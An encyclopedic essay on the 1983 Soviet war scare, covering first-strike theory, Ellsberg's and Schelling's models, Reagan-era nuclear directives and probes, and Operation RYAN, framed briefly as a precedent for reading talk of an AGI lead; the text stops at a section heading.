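# The 1983 Soviet War Scare as a Precedent for Reading Talk of Superiority as First-Strike Intent

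## Nuclear deterrence and the end of détente, 1979 to 1983

The 1983 Soviet war scare was a period of alarm in Moscow about nuclear war with the United States. It lasted from about 1981 to 1984 and reached its height in the autumn of 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer 83. Some Soviet officials seem to have suspected that the exercise was cover for a real attack. Historians still dispute how many did, how strongly, and why.

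The scare came at the end of détente, the easing of relations that had led to a series of arms-control agreements between the superpowers in the 1970s. By 1983 President Ronald Reagan's administration had adopted a directive that American forces must "prevail" in a nuclear war, announced plans for a missile shield, and prepared to station fast new missiles in West Germany. American officials described these steps as deterrence, but to Moscow they could look like preparations for an attack. A nuclear-armed rival now faces a similar problem in interpreting talk by politicians and companies of winning a lasting lead through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive work.

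### Striking first and striking back

A first strike is a nuclear attack that aims to destroy so much of the enemy's nuclear force or command that retaliation would be weak or absent. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive. Deterrence depends on an assured second strike, because neither side will attack if it expects an unbearable reply. Missile submarines are well suited to a second strike because they are hard to find. A missile in the open at a known location is easy to destroy, so it is much more useful to the side that fires first.

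Counterforce means aiming at the enemy's weapons and command posts rather than its cities. Burr (2020), *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, includes a 1950s speech by General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American strategic bomber force. LeMay thought that professional soldiers were deterred by an enemy able to destroy their long-range nuclear weapons, and not, as was popularly believed, by fear for their cities. He planned to attack 954 targets at once, from bomber bases to government control centres. But a force able to do this in reply to an attack can also do it before one. A Soviet general looking at LeMay's list could reasonably have seen the means for a first strike, but he could not have told from it whether the Americans also had first-strike intent, meaning a plan or willingness to attack first.

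A decapitation strike targets leaders and command links so that nobody is left to order retaliation. The idea was old by 1983. Another document that Burr describes shows American planners at NATO's European headquarters giving first priority to "immediate, automatic" attack on 11 political and military control centres, seven of them in the Soviet Union. But the time available had shrunk. Bombers needed hours to reach such targets and intercontinental missiles about half an hour, while a missile based in West Germany would need only minutes.

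Short flight times also undermine launch on warning, the practice of firing one's own missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Launch on warning keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it requires leaders to trust radars and satellites. If the warheads arrive before leaders can wake up, confer and decide, the practice fails, and the remaining way to avoid being hit first is to strike before the enemy launches.

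A state that attacks first may be acting pre-emptively or preventively. From 1961 to 2011 the US Department of Defense defined a pre-emptive attack as one that a state begins on "incontrovertible evidence" that an enemy attack is imminent. In the department's wording, a preventive war is one begun in the belief that conflict is inevitable though not imminent, and that delay would bring greater risk.

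### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no higher authority above them gather power to feel safe, which makes their neighbours feel less safe and prompts them to do the same. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) attributed much of the variation in the dilemma's severity to vulnerability. A state that a surprise attack could destroy has to treat ambiguous signs of menace as clear ones, while a state that would survive the attack can wait.

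Jervis also pointed to a failure of empathy that makes things worse. If a state knows that its weapons are defensive and assumes its rival knows this too, the rival's objections look like proof of hostile intent. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues.

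This explanation does not fit the whole Cold War. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, concluded that the root of the conflict was at best a clash of social systems, and that Soviet leaders wanted and expected more than the status quo. But the arms competition had the features of a security dilemma, at least once the Soviet Union had an assured second strike in the mid-1960s. Jervis argued that seeking superiority was bound to perpetuate the dilemma even when the motive was defensive. He also found that fear often made leaders more careful, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when both sides pressed less hard than they could have. So evidence that Soviet leaders were frightened in 1983 would not by itself show that they were close to attacking.

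### When striking first looks better

How frightened would a calculating leader have to be? Suppose that striking first costs A, that being struck first costs B, and that waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. Let p be the probability that the rival is about to attack. Striking costs A either way. Waiting costs B with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p × B. Striking first looks better when p × B is greater than A, or

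p > A/B.

With invented losses of A = 80 and B = 100, the threshold is 0.8, so a leader would have to be at least 80 per cent sure of an attack before pre-empting made sense. Suppose the rival then acquires a decapitation threat, so that being struck first means losing the government and the power to reply as well as the cities. If that raises B to 160, the threshold falls to 0.5, and the leader needs to be only 50 per cent sure, despite having learned nothing new about the rival's plans. Both figures fall far short of the "incontrovertible evidence" in the American definition.

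The rule is a special case of one that Ellsberg (1960) worked out in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* at the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the US Air Force. He called the threshold the "critical risk". His version also covers the case in which waiting brings a loss, C, even without an attack, because the rival is pulling ahead or one's own alliances are crumbling. The threshold is then (A − C)/(B − C).

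| Case (invented numbers) | A | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 100 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Rival can decapitate | 80 | 160 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rival's retaliation is nearly certain | 95 | 100 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Rival can decapitate and is pulling ahead | 80 | 160 | 40 | 0.33 |

Pre-emptive and preventive motives mix in the last row. If C rises above A, the threshold disappears and attacking looks better even if the rival plans no attack.

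Ellsberg's own example loosely resembles the events of 1983, though the missiles of 1983 were mobile and quick to fire. He considered a proposal to put vulnerable, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. Because a Soviet surprise attack could destroy them, they would hardly make striking first worse for the Soviet Union. But they would make being struck first much worse, and they would make an American first strike more attractive to Americans, which Soviet planners would notice. The Soviet threshold for striking first would therefore fall while the Soviet estimate of p rose. He thought replacing vulnerable weapons with missile submarines would have the opposite effect.

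The case for pre-emption depends on the ratio of A to B. If nuclear war is ruinous whoever starts it, A is nearly as large as B and no realistic suspicion justifies striking first. Jervis judged that Soviet leaders came to see nuclear war as a disaster beyond comprehension. A decapitation threat affects this calculation only to the extent that a leader thinks dying without retaliating is much worse than a war that destroys both countries.

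### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

So far p has been a given. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) studied whether two frightened sides could drive it up, with small initial chances of attack multiplying as each side feared the other's fear. Schelling (1980), a reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives a fuller version, which opens with a householder who meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Both would rather the burglar left. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is.

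Schelling's first finding was that this spiral does not happen between calculating players. He scored peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5, and simultaneous attack at 0. He then gave each side a fixed chance of attacking for no good reason, such as madness or accident, and assumed that both sides knew the chances. At 20 per cent each, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. At 80 per cent each, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at 50 per cent. Below that, worrying about the other side's worry does not make either side more likely to attack, because each can see that the other has no sufficient reason to do so.

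Schelling found two ways that mutual fear could still spiral. In the first, fear makes each man more likely to fire regardless of what he has decided, so each man's nervousness makes the other more afraid. In the second, each government relies on a warning system that may mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. At a given budget, reducing one error increases the other, so a government that grows more afraid will tune its system to miss fewer attacks and accept more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to its rival, which may retune in turn. Schelling showed that this process can stabilize or keep escalating, depending on the numbers. Ellsberg suggested that the interaction matters most when both sides' thresholds are low.

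The reassuring part of Schelling's result depends on both sides knowing the basic chances. Soviet leaders in 1983 did not know the American chance and had to estimate it from what Americans said, what they built and how their forces behaved.

### From the SS-20 to Able Archer 83

- **Late 1970s:** The Soviet Union fielded the SS-20, a mobile, accurate missile with several warheads that could reach most NATO bases in Europe within minutes.
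- **12 December 1979:** NATO decided to answer with new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, while offering talks to limit such weapons.
- **Late December 1979:** Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.
- **4 November 1980:** Reagan won the presidency.
- **May 1981:** Soviet leaders told senior officers of the KGB, the state security service, that the United States was preparing a nuclear attack, and launched Operation RYAN to look for the signs.
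- **November 1982:** Leonid Brezhnev died, and Yuri Andropov succeeded him as General Secretary of the Communist Party.
- **23 March 1983:** Reagan announced research on a missile shield.
- **April 1983:** The US Pacific Fleet held a very large exercise in the North Pacific, and its aircraft flew over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils.
- **1 September 1983:** A Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing all 269 people aboard.
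- **26 September 1983:** Soviet warning satellites falsely reported five American missile launches.
- **7–11 November 1983:** NATO held Able Archer 83.
- **23 November 1983:** The first new American missiles reached West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on them.

In the September false alarm, the Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on high clouds for a missile attack, much like the seagull in Schelling's example. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm. He knew that the system was new and had malfunctioned before, that ground radars had detected nothing, and that a real attack was unlikely to consist of only a few missiles.

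### The men in Moscow

Andropov had run the KGB for fifteen years before he became party leader. As ambassador to Hungary in 1956, he had watched an uprising nearly bring down a communist government before Soviet troops crushed it. By the autumn of 1983 his kidneys had failed and he was governing from a hospital; he died in February 1984. His closest ally on defence was the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, a civilian engineer who had taken charge of Soviet arms production in June 1941, days before Germany's surprise invasion.

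Ustinov and Andropov sat on the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov was not a member, but he ran war planning as chief of the General Staff and defended the shooting down of the Korean airliner to the international press. His deputy, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, replaced him in 1984 and later answered Western interviewers' questions about 1983.

Such a group does not hold a single value of p. Schelling noted that a government's choice in a crisis may depend on who is present and how forceful they are. In late 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was often absent from meetings.

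### When talk counts as evidence

A rival's talk of superiority is evidence that it means to attack if a state planning an attack would be more likely to talk that way than a state that is not. Suppose a leader puts p at 1 per cent, and attackers are twice as likely to boast as other states. Hearing the boast raises p to about 2 per cent, far below every threshold in the table. Attackers could even be less likely to boast, since a state that relies on surprise has good reason to keep quiet, and other states may boast to deter a rival or win votes at home.

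If a leader already puts p at 30 per cent, the same boast raises the estimate to 46 per cent, and a second, independent sign of equal weight raises it to 63 per cent. That is below a threshold of 80 per cent but well above one of 50 per cent. Words can therefore matter a good deal to a leader who already expected the worst and whose margin has been reduced by new weapons.

Soviet leaders' motives are hard to determine. Jervis warned that hope of gain and fear of loss can produce the same hostile conduct, and that official Soviet analyses of the Western threat are often vague and open to several readings.

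## What the United States said and built

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 believing the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in nuclear arms. Many of his administration's secret papers from the next three years are now public, so historians can compare what American officials told one another with what the Soviets could read and watch at the time.

### Directive 13 and Directive 59

In October 1981 Reagan signed *National Security Decision Directive Number 13*, a five-page order on the use of nuclear weapons. Near the start, he called deterring nuclear attack the most fundamental objective of national security. The sentence that later caused trouble comes just after that and is conditional: "Should nuclear attack nonetheless occur, the United States and its Allies must prevail."

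The older way to deter the Soviet Union was to threaten its cities, but American strategists had worried for years that this threat was hard to believe. If the Soviet Union destroyed most American land-based missiles and left the cities alone, a president who then destroyed Moscow would invite the destruction of New York, and a Soviet planner might bet that he would hold back. Deterrence by denial is meant to solve this problem. If Soviet generals expect that American forces could, at every stage of a war, destroy the missiles, armies and command posts needed for a Soviet victory, they have no reason to start one. Reagan therefore wanted the ability to deny the Soviet Union "a military victory at any level of conflict" and to end any war early on favourable terms.

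Denying an enemy victory in a nuclear war requires far more than being able to punish it. Reagan told planners to allocate weapons first to Soviet nuclear forces, then to political and military leaders and their means of control, then to other military forces, war industry and the wider economy. He wanted forces and communications that could last through a nuclear war of "indefinite duration", with a protected reserve for use late in it. Planners also had to prepare ways of sparing the leadership and the economy for a long period, so that Soviet leaders could still stop the war and would have something to save by stopping it. Reagan's policy was to avoid relying on launch on warning while leaving Soviet planners unsure whether the United States would use it.

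None of this amounts to a plan for a first strike, since every use of nuclear weapons in the directive follows a failure of deterrence. But Reagan did not renounce a first strike, and deterrence could fail without a Soviet nuclear attack, for instance through an invasion of West Germany, which NATO reserved the right to answer with nuclear weapons. American plans had also covered pre-emption. The documents that Burr collected show that a Pentagon panel kept it as an option in 1972, and the targeting guidance of 1974 allowed for strikes on strategic warning, meaning intelligence that an attack was coming. A Soviet officer who read all of these documents would have found no intention to launch an unprovoked attack, but some planning for striking first in a crisis.

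The word "prevail" was new, but most of the policy came from Jimmy Carter. In *Presidential Directive/NSC-59*, Carter (1980) had already asked for forces that would convince any adversary that "no plausible outcome would represent a victory". The two orders compare as follows.

| | Carter's Directive 59 (July 1980) | Reagan's Directive 13 (October 1981) |
|---|---|---|
| If deterrence fails | Fight "successfully", so that the enemy misses its war aims and loses more than it gains | "Prevail", and deny the enemy a military victory at any level |
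| How the war should end | On acceptable terms, as favourable as practical | Early, on terms favourable to the United States |
| Main targets of the first reply | Military forces and their control | Nuclear forces first, then leadership, then other forces |
| Launch on warning | Not policy, but planners must have the option ready | Not to be relied on, but Soviet planners must stay uncertain |

Carter aimed to stop the other side from winning, whereas Reagan's Directive 13 used the word "prevail", which in ordinary English means to win. Carter's 1977 strategy had also rejected a disarming first-strike capability, and Directive 13 contains no such rejection. Practice may not have changed much. Colonel William Odom, the White House aide who was central to drafting Carter's Directive 59, later wrote that Reagan's order carried its general thrust "but with less comprehension of what was needed",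 and that little came of it. His remark appears in *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), a collection by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that obtains and publishes formerly secret records.

Carter's drafters had started from the conclusion of a 1978 Pentagon review that Soviet planners had a concept of victory in nuclear war and that American policy had to dissuade them. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's top adviser on Soviet affairs, thought this put too much weight on Soviet military writing. He pointed out that Soviet readers of American military writing could just as easily conclude that the Americans believed in victory. Research since the Cold War has tended to support him, finding that the Soviet leadership knew neither side could win. If so, American officials began to talk of winning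 partly to answer a belief that Soviet leaders did not hold.

The directives were also a poor guide to what American forces would have done, whether read in Moscow or in the White House. Officers in Omaha, Nebraska, wrote the war plan, and few civilians examined it. According to Burr, commanders followed presidential guidance loosely at best. Options that nominally spared cities would have destroyed them, and every option was a large attack. Reagan received his first full briefing on the plan on 26 February 1982. By then, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, launching missiles while under attack was virtually automatic, although in theory the president decided.

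### The Defense Guidance leak

The public learned the substance of the new policy through a leak of the Defense Guidance, a 125-page Pentagon plan for the budget years 1984 to 1988. Fred Iklé, undersecretary of defense, supervised the drafting, and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, signed it in March 1982. Richard Halloran, who received the leaked plan, reported on it in the *New York Times* on 30 May under the headline "Pentagon Draws Up First Strategy for Fighting a Long Nuclear War". His article quoted the demand that American forces prevail and make the Soviet Union seek peace on terms favourable to the United States. The plan also called for a reserve of weapons large enough that the United States would never emerge from a nuclear war disarmed while an enemy could still threaten it.

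"First" was an overstatement, since newspapers had reported in August 1980 on Carter's interest in a prolonged but limited nuclear war. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *Protracted Nuclear War* (2008), Halloran himself concluded that the step from Carter's directive to Weinberger's plan was not so large. But in 1982 the article led the television news, accompanied by film of nuclear tests.

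Weinberger invited Halloran to breakfast and complained civilly that the headline made it seem that the United States was plotting an offensive nuclear war. In public he argued that he was doing his job, and that any defence secretary who planned not to prevail ought to be impeached. Weinberger agreed that winning was impossible, and when Halloran asked how prevailing differed from it, he answered, "We certainly are planning not to be defeated." On 23 August he wrote to 30 American and 40 foreign publications that there could be no winners in a nuclear war and that the administration did not endorse the idea of a protracted one. He argued that American forces had to be able to survive Soviet strikes over an extended period, because only then would the Soviet Union know that an attack could not succeed.

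The historian Theodore Draper replied with an open letter in The New York Review of Books of 4 November 1982. He accused Weinberger of denying a charge that nobody had made. Critics thought that Weinberger was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, as the leaked passages plainly showed, not that he wanted one ("You would be crazy to want one"). Draper's test was whether a state arms far beyond the needs of deterrence. If it does, others may reasonably suspect another purpose. Deterrence requires a finite number of weapons, enough to make an attacker lose more than it could gain. Preparing to prevail in a long war has no such limit, because nobody can work out what such a war would require. Weinberger had applied this reasoning to the Soviet Union in his own letter, and Draper asked why it should not also apply to the United States.

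Draper's criticism of Weinberger's wording is hard to answer, but his argument about strategy was weaker. He thought the submarine force alone could deter any attack. That assumes a president would use it against Soviet cities after an attack that had spared American ones, which the advocates of denial doubted. Draper's test also depends on agreement about how much is enough. Weinberger thought the Soviet Union had more accurate and more powerful land-based missiles and that the United States was catching up, whereas Draper also counted submarines and bombers and saw no gap.

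The American military was not united behind the policy either. General David Jones, the departing chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that he saw little chance of keeping a nuclear war limited and that preparing for a protracted one could become "a bottomless pit". Thomas K. Jones, a civilian official at the Pentagon, was more optimistic, telling the *Los Angeles Times* that the country could recover from a nuclear war in two to four years if people dug holes and covered them with doors and earth. "If there are enough shovels to go around," he said, "everybody's going to make it." His view was far from the Pentagon's mainstream, but it would have been useful to anyone collecting American statements about surviving a nuclear war.

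In public, however, Reagan said in March 1982 that he did not believe a nuclear war could have any winners, and in April he declared, "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In May he signed another secret directive, calling for "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict". The two positions are compatible if prevailing was an instruction to planners and "cannot be won" was a forecast. The private record suggests that Reagan believed his public statements. Before he became president, his advisers had wondered whether he would order retaliation on warning of a Soviet attack, and he disliked the subject so much that one aide was impressed by how readily he agreed to take part in a nuclear exercise.

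That exercise, Ivy League 82, ran from 1 to 5 March 1982. Its scenario included a pre-emptive attack on Washington that killed the president, played by former secretary of state William Rogers, so that officials could test plans for successors hidden around the country to take over. American officials were rehearsing for an attack on their own leadership a year after the KGB had begun looking for signs of an American surprise attack. The National Security Archive notes that they did not yet know Moscow had the same fear. In mid-1983 Weinberger and the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs played a war game called Proud Prophet. They followed standard crisis policy, and the game ended in general nuclear war, with half a billion simulated deaths in the opening exchanges. The political scientist Paul Bracken argues that this result led the administration to tone down its talk about nuclear war, though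 most of the report on the game is still secret.

Soviet analysts could not see Reagan's private unease or the game. They had his public speeches and a leaked plan. An analyst would normally trust the plan more, because its drafters had not expected outsiders to read it.

### The missile shield

On the evening of 23 March 1983 Reagan gave a televised address on defence. About 80 per cent of it was about rearmament, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004). Near the end he asked American scientists for the means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" (Reagan, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, 1983). He warned that the work would probably take decades and promised to respect the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement limiting missile defences. He also said, "We seek neither military superiority nor political advantage."

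Reagan raised the main objection to missile defense himself. He said that defensive systems create ambiguities and that "if paired with offensive systems, they can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy", which no one wanted. But in the same speech he promised to modernize American strategic forces, so he was proposing that pairing.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate why the pairing matters. It gives the number of warheads that get through, assuming that a rival has 1,000, that a first strike would destroy 900 of them, and that a shield stops 80 per cent of whatever arrives.

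| | No shield | 80% shield |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, and receive the full attack | 1,000 | 200 |
| Strike first, and receive what is left | 100 | 20 |

An imperfect shield is most useful to the side that strikes first. If a large country waits and is attacked with 1,000 warheads, a shield that stops 800 still lets through 200, which would ruin the country almost as thoroughly as all 1,000. If the country attacks first and faces only 100 warheads in return, the same shield stops 80, and the remaining 20 would be a catastrophe that a ruthless government could imagine surviving.

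Ellsberg's threshold, the probability of enemy attack above which striking first looks better, can be used to measure how the shield changes the incentive to strike first. Suppose an enemy first strike would deliver 1,000 warheads, a retaliation would deliver 100, and the shield would stop 80 percent of either. Suppose also that 1,000 warheads do 100 units of damage to a country, 200 do 95, 100 do 85 and 20 do 40. The threshold for the shield's owner is then 85/100, or 0.85, without the shield and 40/95, or about 0.42, with it. A shield with a limited number of interceptors favours the attacker even more. Three hundred interceptors that each stopped one warhead would let through 700 of the 1,000 warheads in a first strike but stop all 100 in a retaliation.

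The example depends heavily on assuming that a first strike would destroy nine-tenths of the enemy's force. Draper cited an estimate that Soviet strategic forces had about 6,000 warheads in 1980. At the same percentages, 120 would still get through, and the Soviet Union could add more warheads to offset the shield. In 1969, long before Reagan's speech, a US government working group predicted, as Burr relates, that Soviet leaders would probably see a large programme of damage-limiting forces as a US attempt to gain a first-strike capability, and would very likely respond to it.

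The United States had no missile shield in 1983. By the end of the century, it had spent more than $60 billion on the project without producing a working system, according to the Center for History and New Media. Reagan's speech therefore could not have made an attack more attractive to Americans that autumn. It could, however, make the future look worse to the Soviet Union, which in Ellsberg's formula makes waiting less attractive. Time's *Reagan for the Defense* reported that Andropov called the plan "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union".

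### New missiles

Much of the rest of the programme was also still in development. Reagan had revived the B-1 bomber, which Carter had cancelled, and the Navy was developing a larger and more accurate submarine missile, the Trident D-5. Neither was in service by 1983, and nor was the MX, an accurate intercontinental missile with ten warheads. The Pentagon wanted to put 100 of them in silos that then held older missiles, according to a description of the plan at the time by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Congress argued at length over this basing, which also made the missile's purpose harder to read, because a weapon that the enemy can easily destroy is most useful if fired first. American officials justified the MX as a match for large Soviet missiles that already had the same properties.

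The Pershing II was almost ready. In 1979, NATO had decided to deploy 108 of them in West Germany, along with 464 slower cruise missiles in several countries, in response to the Soviet SS-20. Each Pershing II travelled on a truck-drawn launcher and carried one nuclear warhead. As the warhead fell, a radar in its nose compared the ground below with a stored image and steered it to within about 30 metres of the target, close enough to threaten a buried command post. The 108 missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which had about 1,400 intercontinental missiles in silos, but a decapitation strike, aimed at its leadership, would have needed far fewer missiles than a disarming one.

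Estimates of the flight time vary with the target. According to Soviet records described by the National Security Archive (2018), Andropov told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel in January 1983 that the missile could reach "our territory" in close to six minutes, compared with thirty for a missile fired from America. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the war scare in 1990, estimated as little as eight minutes for hardened targets in the western Soviet Union, according to the defence news site Warrior Maven. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile on its most efficient path covers a distance R in a time of √(2R/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That gives about seven minutes for the 900 km from the bases in southern Germany to the nearest Soviet soil, and between ten and eleven for the distance to Moscow.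 A flatter path is quicker but reduces the missile's range.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether the Pershing II could reach Moscow. The United States gave its range as 1,800 km, while Soviet officials said 2,500 km. The bases at Mutlangen, Neu-Ulm and Heilbronn were all a little over 2,000 km from the Kremlin. If the American figure was right, a missile fired from them could threaten Kiev and Minsk but would fall some 200 km short of the Soviet leadership in Moscow. If the Soviet figure was right, Moscow was well within range, and the Politburo would have had perhaps ten minutes to detect an attack, confirm it and respond. Test flights could not settle the matter for a suspicious observer, because a missile might be able to fly farther than it had in any observed test.

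The American range figure was not wholly reassuring either. The launchers were mobile, and one driven to Lübeck, on the Baltic coast beside the East German border, would have been only about 1,730 km from Moscow. Putting such a weapon within reach of East German artillery would have been strange, but a planner who feared a surprise attack could not have ruled it out on distance alone.

### Probes at the Soviet border

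The United States began a campaign of air and naval probes against the Soviet Union in mid-February 1981, within weeks of the new administration taking office, according to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a CIA monograph that reconstructed the campaign from books and press reports. The first aim was to deter the Soviet Union from sending troops into Poland against the trade union movement Solidarity. The probes were also meant to keep Soviet commanders guessing and to find gaps in their warning system. Bombers flew over the North Pole until Soviet radars switched on, and fighter-bombers flew at the Asian and European borders. William Schneider, a former State Department official who had read the classified reports, recalled that a squadron would fly straight at Soviet airspace, setting off radars and alerts, and turn back at the last minute. At peak times there were several such flights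 a week, at irregular intervals, and then none for weeks.

The evidence for this campaign is weaker than the evidence for the directives. Iklé told an interviewer that nobody wrote anything down, to avoid leaving a paper trail, and much of the detail comes from former officials who had reason to be proud of the campaign. But the National Security Archive quotes a declassified history by the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, which describes the same tactic of flying aircraft toward Soviet airspace and turning back. According to the history, these actions "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did".

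The Navy carried out the most elaborate operations. In August and September 1981 a fleet of 83 American, British, Canadian and Norwegian ships, led by the carrier *Eisenhower*, passed undetected through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The ships kept radio silence, jammed Soviet radars, sent out false signals and evaded a radar satellite that the Soviet Union had launched to find them. Navy fighters then flew from about 1,600 km away to simulate an attack on Soviet reconnaissance planes refuelling in the air. A cruiser and three other ships continued into the Barents Sea and stayed for nine days near the Kola Peninsula, a centre of Soviet naval power.

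In April and May 1983 the Pacific Fleet held its largest exercise to date in the north-west Pacific, with 40 ships including three carrier groups. The fleet came within 720 km of the Kamchatka Peninsula and the submarine port of Petropavlovsk. Asked about it in Congress, the chief of naval operations said that the Soviets there were "as naked as a jaybird" and knew it. American submarines and patrol aircraft also operated inside the protected waters where the Soviet Navy kept many of its missile submarines. These operations bore more directly on a first strike than any of the other probes, because those submarines were a large part of the force the Soviet Union counted on to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

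Such operations are ambiguous evidence of intent. An attacker would want to know which radars could be fooled and where the missile submarines were hiding, but so would a navy preparing for a war that the other side had started, since American strategy called for carriers and submarines to push towards Soviet waters at the beginning of any conflict. American aircraft had also flown along and sometimes across the Soviet border in the 1950s and 1960s to provoke the air defences. Washington stopped deliberate intrusions in 1970, after North Korea shot down a Navy reconnaissance plane. Fischer thought Moscow presumably understood that the later probes were partly tit-for-tat and did not see a fixed plan in them, but that it had learned what Washington could do in a war.

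In early April 1983, during a Pacific exercise, planes from the American carriers *Midway* and *Enterprise* flew a simulated bombing run over a military installation on Zeleny, a small island in the Habomai group at the southern end of the Kurils. Soviet forces had held the islands since 1945, and Japan claimed them. The Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington protested. The Joint Staff conceded that its aircraft had probably passed over the chain, but the State Department rejected the protest, saying the United States did not regard the island as Soviet territory. Soon afterwards two Soviet aircraft flew over Nunivak Island in Alaska, the first overflight of American territory by a Soviet bomber since 1969. The chargé warned that the United States would be responsible for the consequences of any repeat of the Zeleny overflight, and Andropov ordered his forces to shoot down any aircraft that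 crossed into Soviet territory again.

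## How Operation RYAN searched for signs of attack

Two years before he gave that order, Andropov, then head of the KGB, had told its officers to watch for American preparations for a nuclear strike. The search became Operation RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". For years, most of what historians knew about it came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. Files from Ukraine and East Germany have since confirmed much of his account. They also show that in the autumn of 1983 the programme was far less complete than the orders he brought out suggest.

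### Andropov's two speeches

On 25 March 1981 Andropov secretly briefed KGB officers on the party congress that had just ended. He thought international tension had not been so acute since the war with Germany. He explained that in nuclear strategy each side tries to disable as many vital installations as possible with one strike, so the side that better knows the other's intentions gains the advantage "long before the missiles hit the target". Foreign intelligence therefore had to be sure not to miss "the real risk of the outbreak of war". The National Security Archive, which published the speech from the Ukrainian KGB archive, points out that Andropov had no evidence that NATO intended such an attack.

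Andropov repeated the order on 25 May at a larger conference, with Brezhnev present. He now wanted "concrete information about all important details" of the enemy's preparations, not just a general picture. Gordievsky and the historian Christopher Andrew had described this speech in 1991, and Andropov did give it, according to the Ukrainian text. But he did not use the name RYAN or mention the joint work with military intelligence, the GRU, that they had reported. Nor was nuclear attack the only subject. In the Stasi's *Note About the Talks of Comrade Minister [Mielke]* (1983), a record kept by the East German security ministry, a senior KGB man named Zinyov recalled that the demand in May 1981 was for "no surprise", which he took to cover espionage, terrorism, the economy, morale and even the construction industry.

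In 1979 a KGB research institute began looking for ways to get early warning of a Western first strike, according to *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer). Fischer writes in his CIA monograph that early in 1981 KGB analysts used a computer program to estimate world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) quotes files showing that by 1988 the CIA believed RYAN "resulted from high-level political concern".

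Andropov was less certain of an attack than his orders implied. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the East German minister for state security, that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one, and hoped to gain enough superiority to win without fighting. He added that he might be wrong. The search had begun two months earlier, and Reagan did not sign Directive 13 until October.

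### The instruction to London

In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent the head of its London station a top-secret "permanent operational assignment". According to Gordievsky, station chiefs across the West, in Japan and in parts of the Third World received the same order, marked "strictly personal".

The drafters assumed that a Western attack would come as secretly and quickly as possible, perhaps "under the guise of maneuvers, training, etc." But they also assumed that Western governments would need a substantial period to prepare after deciding to attack, and that officers on the spot might notice signs of the preparations. The telegram therefore included an accurate account of American alert levels and a list of seven "immediate" and thirteen "prospective" tasks.

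The officers had until June or September 1983 to find out where government leaders would go in a war, where the civil-defence shelters were, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Other tasks covered the heads of banks, the people who would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, their lines of communication and the places that stored the missiles. The officers had to start at once to watch the government bodies and counter-intelligence services that would be involved in a nuclear war, and to report on them at least every two weeks. The National Security Archive judged many of these signs very poor evidence of an attack, but thought that activity at missile depots or among the decision-makers might have revealed one.

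Headquarters wanted a longer "period of anticipation" so that the Soviet Union could take "retaliatory measures". The Archive's editors and the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer take this to mean a pre-emptive attack. The warning could certainly have been used that way, but a few days' notice could also have let Soviet commanders protect much of their second-strike force without firing anything. Only 15 to 18 per cent of Soviet missile submarines were normally on patrol or on their way to it, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB). The others might have needed several days to prepare, and no bombers stood on runway alert.

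In 1991 Gordievsky and Andrew published a facsimile of only the document's first page, with the rest in English translation, but the evidence supporting the document has since grown. The KGB reported to Brezhnev that during 1981 it had strengthened its work to prevent "a possible sudden outbreak of war by the enemy", and Czechoslovak, Bulgarian and East German files describe the same programme. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) recounts that the British debriefed Gordievsky about 150 times, took 6,000 pages of notes and found no significant inaccuracies. A Czechoslovak intelligence officer who worked with the KGB on RYAN separately told the CIA that his Soviet colleagues were obsessed with the parallel between 1983 and 1941, the year of Germany's surprise invasion.

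This evidence supports Gordievsky's account of what the KGB asked for. It is weaker evidence of how Moscow used the answers, which he could not see as an officer at the London station. He is also the only source for the flash telegrams that he says reached the stations during Able Archer 83.

### The computer model

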